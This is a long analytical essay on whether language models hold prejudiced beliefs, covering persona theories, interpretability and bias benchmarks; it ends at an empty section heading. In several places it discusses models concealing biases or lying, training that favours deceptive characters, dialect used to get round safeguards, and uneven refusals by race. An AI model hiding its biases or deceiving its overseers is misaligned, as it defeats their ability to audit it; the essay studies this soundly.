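Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to identify a model's propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, desires and suppositions, each directed at a complete claim. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, the concepts of women, men, managing and being worse could all be active whether a model represented women as worse managers than men or the reverse. An association between these concepts therefore wouldn't show which claim the model believed, if it believed either.

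We also need to know what attitude the system takes toward the claim. Chalmers uses the example "Australians are unsuccessful". A system could believe this, want it to be true, assign it a probability or suppose it for the sake of argument. In another of his examples, a system might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal. The belief could be accurate and useful to a bank that wanted to treat the group fairly, while a system with the goal would be trying to harm the group.

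Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes stored in a model's weights from those present in its activations at a given moment. A stereotype might be stored in the weights but play no part when the model ranks applicants. He proposes a long-term project called "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. With this log, a company could check whether its hiring model was treating "women are worse managers" as true when it chose a man.

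### When suppression leaves an attitude behind

Suppose researchers find a state in a base model that represents women as worse managers than men, and post-training then stops the model from saying so. On a representationalist view, the model still believes this only if the same state remains, with the same content, and still drives behaviour as a belief with that content would.

If the state still lowers women's rankings, the attitude has persisted, even if the model never states it. If the state remains but no longer affects anything the model does, it is not a belief, because it fails the requirement of use. If the state is gone and the model still favours men, something else must be causing the preference.

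It matters how the state affects behaviour, because a model may have to represent a stereotype to reject it. The state that represents women as worse managers could be what lets the model recognise a sexist question and refuse to answer. Editing that state would change the output, so it would pass a simple test of whether the model uses it, but it would be functioning more like a list of banned phrases than a belief. Researchers should therefore disable the state and check the model's decisions as well as its refusals. If men lose their advantage in the rankings, the state was probably functioning as a belief in those decisions, but if the only change is that the model stops refusing, it probably wasn't.

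The state's role in the base model also needs checking. If the state only helped to predict what sexists write, it survived post-training but didn't start as a belief. If it now affects hiring decisions, post-training may have helped to turn knowledge of a stereotype into something more like acceptance of it.

If another part of a model always cancels the effect of a prejudiced internal state, a dispositionalist would say that the state can't make the model prejudiced. A representationalist could say that it does, but would have to explain how a state that never affects a decision plays the role of a belief.

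### Which of a billion contents?

Schwitzgebel objects that there is often no fact about the exact content of a stored representation. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She may be acting on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge. If these descriptions vary in nine ways with ten options each, there are a billion of them, and she would probably agree with them all. It seems absurd to suppose that exactly one of them, or exactly 37, caused her to get up.

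The hiring model raises the same problem. Its state might represent women as worse managers, as less suited to large teams, or as less natural leaders, and there may be no fact about which of these is the state's content.

A representationalist can reply that the state needn't be like a sentence. Chalmers counts map-like representations as attitudes in a broad sense if they have content about the world that can be true or false. A map that places a church north of a pub is wrong if the church is to the west, and we needn't decide whether its content is "the church is north of the pub" or "the pub is south of the church". Likewise, researchers needn't decide whether a model's state means "women are worse managers" or "women are less natural leaders", but they do need to distinguish both from "most managers are men" and "people say that women are worse managers", which would call for a different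 verdict. Testing how the state affects the model's ranking of women with known records can help them do so.

This reply works, but a rich map implies many things that its owner has never worked out. If the map contains a hidden contradiction, standard logic lets you derive anything from it. To avoid saying that the model believes all of this, a representationalist has to count as beliefs only what the model can readily use. That makes the view more like dispositionalism than its defenders might want.

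### Why internal methods still need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. They also object that probing can reflect the researcher's own concepts. In the Othello research, labelling squares by colour gave very different results from labelling them by whose turn it was. Someone who searches a model for sexist beliefs may find a state that fits the label, even if the model uses that state for something else.

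They draw a lesson from research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists first studied the fish by applying signals to their whole bodies. The scientists later learned, by watching the fish hunt, that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who study a model only with statements such as "women are bad at managing people" may learn how it handles openly sexist statements but miss how it ranks applicants.

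This is a strong objection to relying on probes alone, but a representationalist can accept it. Showing that a state drives a model's decisions requires looking at those decisions, so the condition of use already requires evidence from behaviour. Friedman and Duede agree that internal research is worth doing.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of evidence to tell belief from acceptance. They could vary how serious the consequences of a bad appointment would be and measure how strongly the state affected the hiring model's rankings each time. If the model stopped relying on the claim that women are worse managers when the consequences would be serious, the claim would look more like a convenient rule of thumb than a belief.

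## Personas: whose belief would it be?

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a speech by Frank, a factory foreman in 1962 who is certain that women can't manage people, and the chatbot writes a convincing one. Before we can apply any account of belief, we have to decide whose belief it would be. It could belong to the model's weights, the conversation, the Assistant that agreed to write the speech, or Frank, or there may be nobody here who believes that women can't manage people.

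### Models as simulators

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing roles. In the simplest kind of chatbot, the system prompt is a short script that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model just continues it. If the conversation begins to resemble a love triangle, the model may start writing as the rejected lover, because that character is common in its training text.

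Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a character than a stage actor who has learned one part in advance. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and each new word rules some of them out. The researchers compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not pick one at all, and instead give whatever answers fit its earlier ones. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

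This shows that models needn't commit themselves where nothing requires it, but some of their answers do stay the same. A good chatbot will name Paris as the capital of France however often you regenerate the answer. Similarly, if a hiring model recommends men for management at the same rate in every batch of reruns, something about it is stable, unlike the object in the game.

Shanahan and colleagues separate the characters from the simulator that produces them, and hold that the simulator has no beliefs. On this view, users who trick a chatbot into abuse have shown only that the model learned from text by all sorts of people and can play the nasty ones, though they often think they have exposed its real nature. That seems right about Frank, since being able to write him is no better evidence of sexism in a model than in a novelist. But the paper is mainly about models before post-training,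 and it is less obvious that the model itself has no beliefs once developers have trained it to be one particular character.

### How post-training picks a character

The persona selection model extends the idea to post-trained chatbots. Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about which of the model's many characters the Assistant is. As a formula, an example with prompt x and approved answer y changes the probability of a character c like this:

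P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Training a model on an answer raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. This would explain some otherwise puzzling results. For example, after researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, it also began giving 38 as the number of US states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

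Suppose, using invented percentages, that before post-training the Assistant has a 60% chance of being a sincere egalitarian, 20% of being a polite sexist and 20% of being an open sexist. The developers train the model to reject "women are bad at managing people". The egalitarian and the polite sexist would each reject it 95% of the time, and the open sexist 5% of the time. After two examples, the probability of the open sexist falls below 0.1%, but that of the polite sexist rises to 25% and that of the egalitarian to 75%. More examples of the same kind would hardly change these probabilities. To separate the two remaining characters, any such training would have to include a task they would do differently, such as ranking matched applicants.

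If developers want a model to keep its instructions secret, Marks and colleagues advise training it to say that it can't reveal them. Training it to deny having any instructions, they argue, would favour characters who lie. By the same reasoning, if a model has information that its own decisions are biased, training it to insist that it has no biases could favour a character who conceals them.

A model can also contradict itself without any character concealing anything. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is telling the truth. A hiring model might likewise play an egalitarian when it answers questions about women and a recruiter with old-fashioned views of women when it reads applications.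 Neither character would combine egalitarian views with biased reactions, as Juliet the professor does.

Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish switching personas from lying. Marks and colleagues report that one pattern in the activations of Claude Opus 4.5 appears both when the model withholds something it knows and when it reads stories about people hiding their thoughts. If that pattern also appeared whenever the model denied a stereotype, that would be evidence that the model was concealing something.

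Marks and colleagues don't claim that characters explain everything a chatbot does. Some people picture the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. If they were right, neither Frank's speech nor the Assistant's denials would tell us much about what the creature believed. Others see the model as more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals. Marks and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, but they note that post-trained models mostly write like base models when the text isn't a conversation, which one wouldn't expect from a creature with its own goals.

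### Who believes what Frank says?

The weights are the least promising candidate. As Congdon summarises Chalmers's argument, they are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. That isn't decisive, because a sleeping person also does very little and still has beliefs. But the same weights can produce both Frank and his daughter, who runs the factory better than he did. If the weights believed whatever their characters said, they would believe what both Frank and his daughter say. It makes more sense to conclude that neither character's speech shows what the weights believe, if they believe anything.

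Chalmers also rejects the hardware, since a company's machines handle many conversations at once and may pass a single conversation between them. He settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing persists through a conversation whose replies come from machines in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, linked only by the notes. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* answers with Chalmers's example of the Amazon shopping cart, which persists although it runs on machines around the world. The example shows that an object can persist without staying on one machine, but not that the object has a mind.

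If the thread is the believer, whether it shares Frank's prejudice depends on how Frank was introduced. The novelist's thread contains a request, a speech and perhaps an offer to make the ending angrier, and the best interpretation is that a writer is doing a job. But a company could also set up a chatbot as Frank from the first line and never let him step out of character. Nothing in that thread would suggest a writer, so the thread would have the quasi-belief that women can't manage, while thousands of other threads on the same weights had the opposite quasi-belief.

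Congdon objects that a quasi-belief is of limited use if a single prompt can reverse it. Someone who thinks the believer is the conversation thread can reply that the prompt created a new believer rather than changing an existing one's mind. This reply works well when the prompt comes first, but less well when a user introduces the Frank persona halfway through a conversation, because the same thread then has to hold one view and then the other.

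In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the character holds the beliefs. Following Dennett, they argue that characters are "real patterns", because we can predict a conversation far more efficiently by ascribing mental states to the character than by studying the machinery. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't qualify, because we can predict what happens to a volleyball without ascribing beliefs to it. In their view, a character's mind arises from the interaction between the user and the model, so it doesn't matter how many machines are involved. They claim only that this view is plausible for those who accept interpretivism.

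If a user argued with Frank for a whole afternoon, we would have to use his opinion of women to predict his replies, so on this view he might really hold that opinion. But Keeling and Street also discuss two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a subservient bard. The queen's attitudes help to predict the game, yet she has no mind, because we can explain the game more simply with two players than with two players and two extra minds. Frank is like the queen if the Assistant will drop the role to fix a comma and then resume it. In that case the Assistant is the better candidate for having beliefs, and it doesn't share Frank's opinion. This argument is weaker against a Frank who can never step out of character.

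Fictionalists hold that there is no believer. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. *Fictionalism about Personas* applies a similar view to the Assistant, on the grounds that nobody has explained how training would give a model the persona's mental states. On this view, nobody holds Frank's opinion, just as nobody has Iago's grudge against Othello. But the Assistant's respect for women is then as fictional as Frank's contempt for them, so a company can't use fictionalism to dismiss the contempt while advertising the respect.

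### Is the Assistant just another character?

Chalmers has said that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a forum post, reports that Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, replied by asking what Claude is doing when it writes lines for John F. Kennedy. The post's answer is that Kennedy is a poor model for a chatbot to have of itself, because a chatbot playing him can't phone Jacqueline and knows more programming languages than he could have known. A chatbot playing an AI assistant runs into fewer contradictions, because it does have users and files.

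This is a good reason to expect the Assistant to be more stable than Kennedy, but not to expect it to be unprejudiced, because running a program won't show that a prejudiced belief about women managers is wrong. The post accepts that reality doesn't determine all of the Assistant's traits. Attitudes to social groups are probably among those it leaves undetermined.

There is some experimental evidence that the Assistant is special. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarise 30 news articles in the voices of 22 characters, and then asked it, in each voice, whether it had written each summary. The Assistant gave a probability of 89% to having written the librarian's summaries and 5% to having written the pirate's. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor of the answer was

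H(Assistant) − H(character)

where H is how uncertain the model is, on average, about each next token of the summary when it reads in that voice. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive voices, the Assistant was among the three best reference points.

So even when the model speaks as a pirate, it seems to compare text with what the Assistant would have written. If it also does this when speaking as Frank, his speech is more like an actor's performance than a change of mind. But the result is a correlation in one model, and it concerns who wrote a sentence, not who agrees with it.

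### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how a model's activations change with the character it plays. They tested three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under each of five system prompts. The researchers discarded answers that weren't in character and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a point for each role in a high-dimensional space. They then looked for the directions in which these points differed most.

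The main direction was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the far end on the consultants' side, but nearer the middle in the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation as the Assistant minus its average across the roles it played fully. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, which suggests that pre-training creates the space of characters and post-training moves the model to one end of it.

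A model doesn't always stay close to the Assistant persona. The researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but they drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to trick them. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation.

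Models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the axis measures how Assistant-like a model is, not how morally good it is. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers.

One prompt cast Llama as an author who advocates the subjugation of women, and asked how institutions should allow for women's limitations. Llama proposed restricting women to advisory roles in politics. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the Assistant persona, Llama recommended tackling stereotypes, but it also recommended training to address "perceived skill gaps" among women. In this single hand-picked answer, Llama no longer wrote as the sexist author, but it may have kept some of his premise that women are limited.

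The drift results also bear on biased decisions. Ranking applicants and assigning workshops are short, well-defined tasks, the kind that keeps a model close to the Assistant. If a gap between men and women appears in these tasks, we can't easily attribute it to drift into a theatrical role. The model could still be playing another character, though, because a prejudiced consultant might be just as far along the axis as a fair one.

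We also can't assume that one model's characters behave like another's. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a character at a time, such as its gender or its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds of its answers changed. They tested 57 attributes in seven small open models, each before and after post-training. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but a character's gender came to matter less in all three kinds of task. The pattern of changes in one model was little help in predicting the changes in another. In 40 of 42 attempts, predictions based on another model's pattern, adjusted for overall strength, were worse than predictions that assumed training had scaled every effect equally.

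### When a voice becomes an attitude

A model has to be able to write Frank to predict text well. If post-training mostly changes which character answers by default, that ability should survive it. That would explain why GPT-4 agreed with stereotypes under a hostile system prompt. It would also explain why prompts that assigned a villainous role in the Assistant Axis study produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when the same questions were asked plainly. On the persona view, a prejudiced output that returns under role play is therefore not a sign of a persisting attitude, because the model can write both a character who asserts the claim and an Assistant who rejects it without anyone having to believe it.

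The answer changes if the prejudice also affects what the Assistant does in its own voice. Characters do seem to influence one another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model usually gave the two about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote in the user's voice.

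For prejudice, the influence would have to go the other way, from characters like Frank to the Assistant. Researchers could test for this by having a model write Frank's speech and then, in the same conversation, rank matched male and female applicants as itself. If men ranked higher than they do without the speech, Frank's prejudice would have carried over to the Assistant. A gap that appears without Frank in the conversation is more serious, because the bias is then part of the Assistant's default behavior.

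Even then, the bias may not be the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a novel says water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character ignorant on purpose or may not have known the true boiling point. Similarly, a model might represent the Assistant as someone who thinks men make better managers. Or it might represent the Assistant as fair but portray it inaccurately, because the model's own representation of a good manager is skewed. In the second case the bias belongs to the model in its role as author, although the author was supposed to have no opinions.

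### If all the characters share it

Suppose researchers give the hiring task to 200 of a model's characters, and 190 of them favour men for management by about the same margin. It would be odd to attribute 190 separate prejudices to the characters and none to the model that produced them all. Readers make a similar inference about a novelist whose female characters are all helpless.

A defender of the simulator view could say that the model is only being accurate. If most real recruiters favour men, most of a faithful simulator's recruiters will too, and a historian who describes the foremen of 1962 as sexist isn't sexist for saying so. Researchers could check this by looking at characters who should be exceptions, such as campaigners for women's equality. If real campaigners chose the man half the time and simulated ones chose him 65% of the time, accuracy would not explain the extra 15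 points. This comparison needs data from real people. Zhou and colleagues found that models which respond more strongly to a persona can match human survey answers less well.

The coin toss suggests that the attitude might instead be the Assistant's, and only look universal because it affects how the model plays other characters. Testing the base model would help decide between these explanations, because it has had no post-training to make the Assistant its default character. If the base model's characters favoured men by the same margin, the attitude would probably have come from pre-training.

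If a bias passed both tests, an interpretivist would have good reason to treat the model itself as the believer, because one ascription could replace 190. A representationalist would also want to find the same internal state producing the bias in every character. In the Assistant Axis study, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, but it could also include associations that every character shares.

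## Tests of what models say and do

Most claims that chatbots are secretly prejudiced are based on how the chatbots behave in word games, rankings and recommendations. These results support a claim about belief only if they rule out some of the five rival explanations: deletion, masking, redirection, a test that measured something else, and a different persona.

### Two tests borrowed from psychology

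Bai and colleagues first confirmed that GPT-4 looked unprejudiced on existing tests. When a question about two people gave too little information to choose between them, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then ran two new tests on eight chatbots, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Meta's Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes (nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health) and used 33,600 different prompts.

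In the word association test, the model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names after each. The list might contain seven words about home and weddings and seven about the office, with Julia and Ben as the names. The score is

bias = share of home words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A perfectly stereotyped split scores 1, the opposite split scores −1, and a model that chose names at random would average 0. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35 here. The paper's own worked example divides by the number of words in each category, as above.)

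In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 paired "boy" with five of the seven sciences and "girl" with five of the seven humanities, for a score of 0.43. In another, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1, though it may have treated "white" and "black" as colours. Averaged over the eight models, the scores showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The two exceptions involved names of Asian and Hispanic origin. For sexual orientation, the bias was in favour of gay people.

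In the relative decision test, which includes the question about Julia and Ben's workshops, a model writes profiles of two people and then divides two options between them. In another question, a Black and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so 50% means no bias. The models again showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a job as a secretary and the white candidate for a job as an executive.

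Having to choose between two people can make a tiny preference look large. If a model rated Ben's suitability at 7.1 out of 10 and Julia's at 7.0, and always picked the higher, it would choose Ben every time. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, and the bias shrank. In 91% of cases, it agreed that female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. By contrast, we would expect someone who believed that girls were bad at science to discourage a girl from studying it even if no boy was applying. But GPT-4 was still less willing to assign an unfavourable option to someone from an advantaged group than to someone from a disadvantaged one.

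Bai and colleagues also report that the word scores predict the decisions. Each extra point on the word test was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group. This figure is an odds ratio, although they describe it as an increase in the chance of such a decision. If the probability were 50% at a score of 0, the odds at a score of 1 would be 2.68 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

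A bigger problem with this figure is that the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, one after the other. GPT-4 may have assigned Julia to the weddings workshop because that matched its earlier text, where it had written "Julia" next to "wedding". The evidence would be more convincing if word scores from one set of conversations predicted decisions in another.

These results make it unlikely that post-training deleted the associations from the larger models. The prompts didn't ask the models to play a bigot, so a hostile persona isn't an obvious explanation. But the researchers tested only finished chatbots, and they would have needed to test the same models before post-training to tell masking from redirection.

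The word test may well measure knowledge of stereotypes rather than belief in them. Someone who has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" has little to go on except what people associate with those names, so a committed egalitarian might give the same answers. Bai and colleagues partly accept this. They don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The decisions are better evidence, since an egalitarian who knew the stereotype would have no reason to act on it.

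The blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* argues that these results are unsurprising because post-training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompt, so a sufficiently different prompt will bring back what the model learned earlier. The size of the effect also depends on the researchers' choice of prompts, and there is no agreed way to make that choice. The post suggests giving more weight to tasks people are likely to use a model for, such as ranking CVs. By that standard, the hiring question counts for more than the drawing competition.

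### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing people recordings of the same message in two dialects and asking what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the models gave to various adjectives as the next word.

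The prompts never mentioned race. The score for each adjective was the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the standard one, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean the dialect made no difference.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives it most strongly favoured were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they gave it only text in African American English, the adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the stereotypes linked to the dialect were closest to those that white American students reported in a 1933 survey, but even more negative. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models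 convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time.

To study the effect of training on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable). When the prompt named the group, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt instead used text in African American English, the rating went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. GPT-3.5 was a later model that also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, and those differences may have contributed to the results.

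This is good evidence that human feedback didn't delete the dialect association. There is also no sign of redirection, because the dialect stereotypes didn't get significantly stronger as the open ones became more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. But they also argue that dialect prejudice is a fundamentally different kind of bias from open racial stereotypes. If it is, feedback may have fixed the open stereotypes and left the dialect prejudice alone, without concealing anything. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence linking the two, such as a single internal state that produced both GPT-3's insults about African Americans and GPT-3.5's judgements about the dialect.

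It is also unclear what the models would have to believe. The researchers found that neither a general dislike of dialects nor a dislike of non-standard English could fully explain their results. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) separates race from prestige by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four versions and measured how strongly each version suggested adjectives such as "reliable" or "risky" for a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate.

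All ten models attached more negative adjectives to African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than to standard American English, and Pidgin did worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the models assessed tenants, but worse in closer relationships such as sharing a home. A simple belief that Nigerians are bad people to live near or rent to would count against both Nigerian varieties in every role, so it doesn't explain this pattern. The models seem to respond both to who uses a variety and to its status. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the study may partly measure reactions to a model's imitation of Nigerian writing. The results are evidence against deletion but don't favour any of the other explanations.

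In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate the same kind of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. When given one tweet at a time, the models rated standard English more favourably, but most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences were largest for "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", and smallest for "determined". The prompts were about the tweet, and the first three words can describe writing as easily as a person, so much of the difference could be a harsh judgement of informal prose. Such a judgement would still be unfair to the people who write that way, but it would be different from believing that they are lazy.

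The gap grew when a prompt included both versions of a tweet. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 showed even more bias when the prompt also labeled each tweet's dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* describes earlier research on German dialects that also found stronger stereotypes when the prompt named the dialect.

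Hofmann and colleagues' results might lead us to expect the opposite, because naming the group had improved the models' answers. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, whereas the later study named a way of writing. Even so, the new results count against a simple version of masking in which safeguards switch on whenever a prompt identifies the group. They are compatible with safeguards that respond to a narrower set of words or questions.

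Haq and Saldías (2026) studied which words set off refusals in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, and varied either the user's stated identity or the dialect of the request. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was a Black man than one who said he was a white man. The other model, Qwen 3, never refused. Gemma often answered a prompt under one identity and refused the same prompt under another, so the topic alone can't explain the refusals.

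In Haq and Saldías's study, Gemma avoided answering 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the request was in African American English and 95 times when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Leaving out the statement of identity seems to have made most of the difference, although Haq and Saldías say that writing in dialect works as a "jailbreak", or a way around a model's safeguards. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals in the study were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and some may have been confusion, but that wouldn't explain why a Black user got more of them than a white one. The study supports the idea that some safeguards depend on explicit mentions of race. The masking explanation partly depends on this, but the study doesn't show what, if anything, those safeguards mask.

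### The same groups in seven tasks

If post-training redirects a stereotype, a model should avoid it in some tasks and express it in others. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (April 2026), researchers at the company Enkrypt AI tested seven recent models on seven tasks covering nine kinds of bias, including bias about caste, accent and political party. A model's score on each task is the share of its answers that were stereotyped, not counting refusals.

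| Task | Random choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.1, no reasoning | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Write a short comparison of two people | – | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Finish a sentence about a person | – | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
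| Fill in the blank with a group | 0.25 with four options | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choose what happens next | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Assign two people to a higher and a lower role | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The paper's scores don't support its main claim, that models resist stereotypes when a task is obviously about bias and reproduce them when it isn't. In the most obvious test of bias, a choice between two people, every model gave the stereotyped answer at least 91% of the time when it answered. Four of the seven models had a higher average score on tasks openly about bias than on disguised ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the averages were 0.85 and 0.47 respectively.

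Some results reversed the stereotype. GPT-5.4-mini gave the lower-status role to the person from the marginalised group only 7% of the time, even though the prompt told it to assign the roles "based on common societal perceptions". Post-training may have taught it to overcorrect. Kimi K2's score of 0.98 on the same task is much less informative, because a model that followed the instruction would get that score by reporting what people think.

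Claude Haiku's 0.16 for judging plausibility, which also looks like a reversal, could come from a habit of choosing the second sentence, because the sentence with the marginalised group always came first. When choosing what happens next, all seven models scored below 0.5, the paper's neutral point. But only one of that task's three options is stereotyped, so choosing at random would score 0.33. Five models scored clearly below 0.33, which shows that they avoided the stereotyped option, but picking a neutral option instead doesn't reverse a stereotype.

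The near-perfect scores for filling in blanks show that post-training hasn't removed these models' knowledge of stereotypes. Given a description such as "pure and sacred" and a list of castes, they nearly always choose the stereotypical one. But the prompt asks for the most "contextually logical" choice, so their answers are little evidence that they accept the stereotypes.

The refusals are the clearest evidence of masking. On the same fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused 13.6% of prompts that paired race with a negative description, but only 3.4% of those that paired it with a positive one. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models did answer, they almost always gave the stereotyped answer to both kinds of prompt. So post-training seems to have made them more reluctant to say who is "polluted" than who is "pure", but left them able to give the stereotyped answer to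 both.

Despite its title, the study can't show that training redirected anything, because it includes no model from before post-training. The researchers argue that the unevenness in other models must come from safety training, because Grok, which they consider less thoroughly trained for safety, is biased across all the tasks. But Grok's score also fell to 0.26 when it chose what happens next. A simpler explanation for much of the unevenness is that the seven tasks measure different things.

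### Decisions about Muslim applicants

A better test would give a model a realistic decision and change only the person's group. The benchmark *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, June 2026) proposes a way to do this for religion. It has five versions of each of 1,200 prompts, identical except that the person is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Some prompts ask the model to screen job applicants or assess loan applications using written criteria. The evidence in these cases is deliberately ambiguous, so a fair model could decide either way, but it shouldn't systematically decide against the Muslim applicant.

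The paper reports large gaps between Muslim and other applicants, but it states that its numbers are placeholders until the researchers repeat the experiments. It therefore provides a method but no findings, and does not rule out any of the five explanations.

The method could rule out some alternative explanations. Because the two applications differ in a single phrase, any consistent difference in the decisions has to come from the applicant's religion or the way the prompt expresses it. The prompt also calls for a recommendation under fixed criteria rather than a report of what society thinks, so it would be much harder to say that the test measured only knowledge of stereotypes.

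Mohammad and Sheikh define decision asymmetry as the average size of the difference between paired decisions, ignoring its direction. A model that tossed a fair coin for every applicant would give the two members of a pair different decisions half the time, so its asymmetry would be 50 percentage points without any bias. They also plan to report the direction of the differences, which is the figure that bears on prejudice.

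### Reasoning before answering

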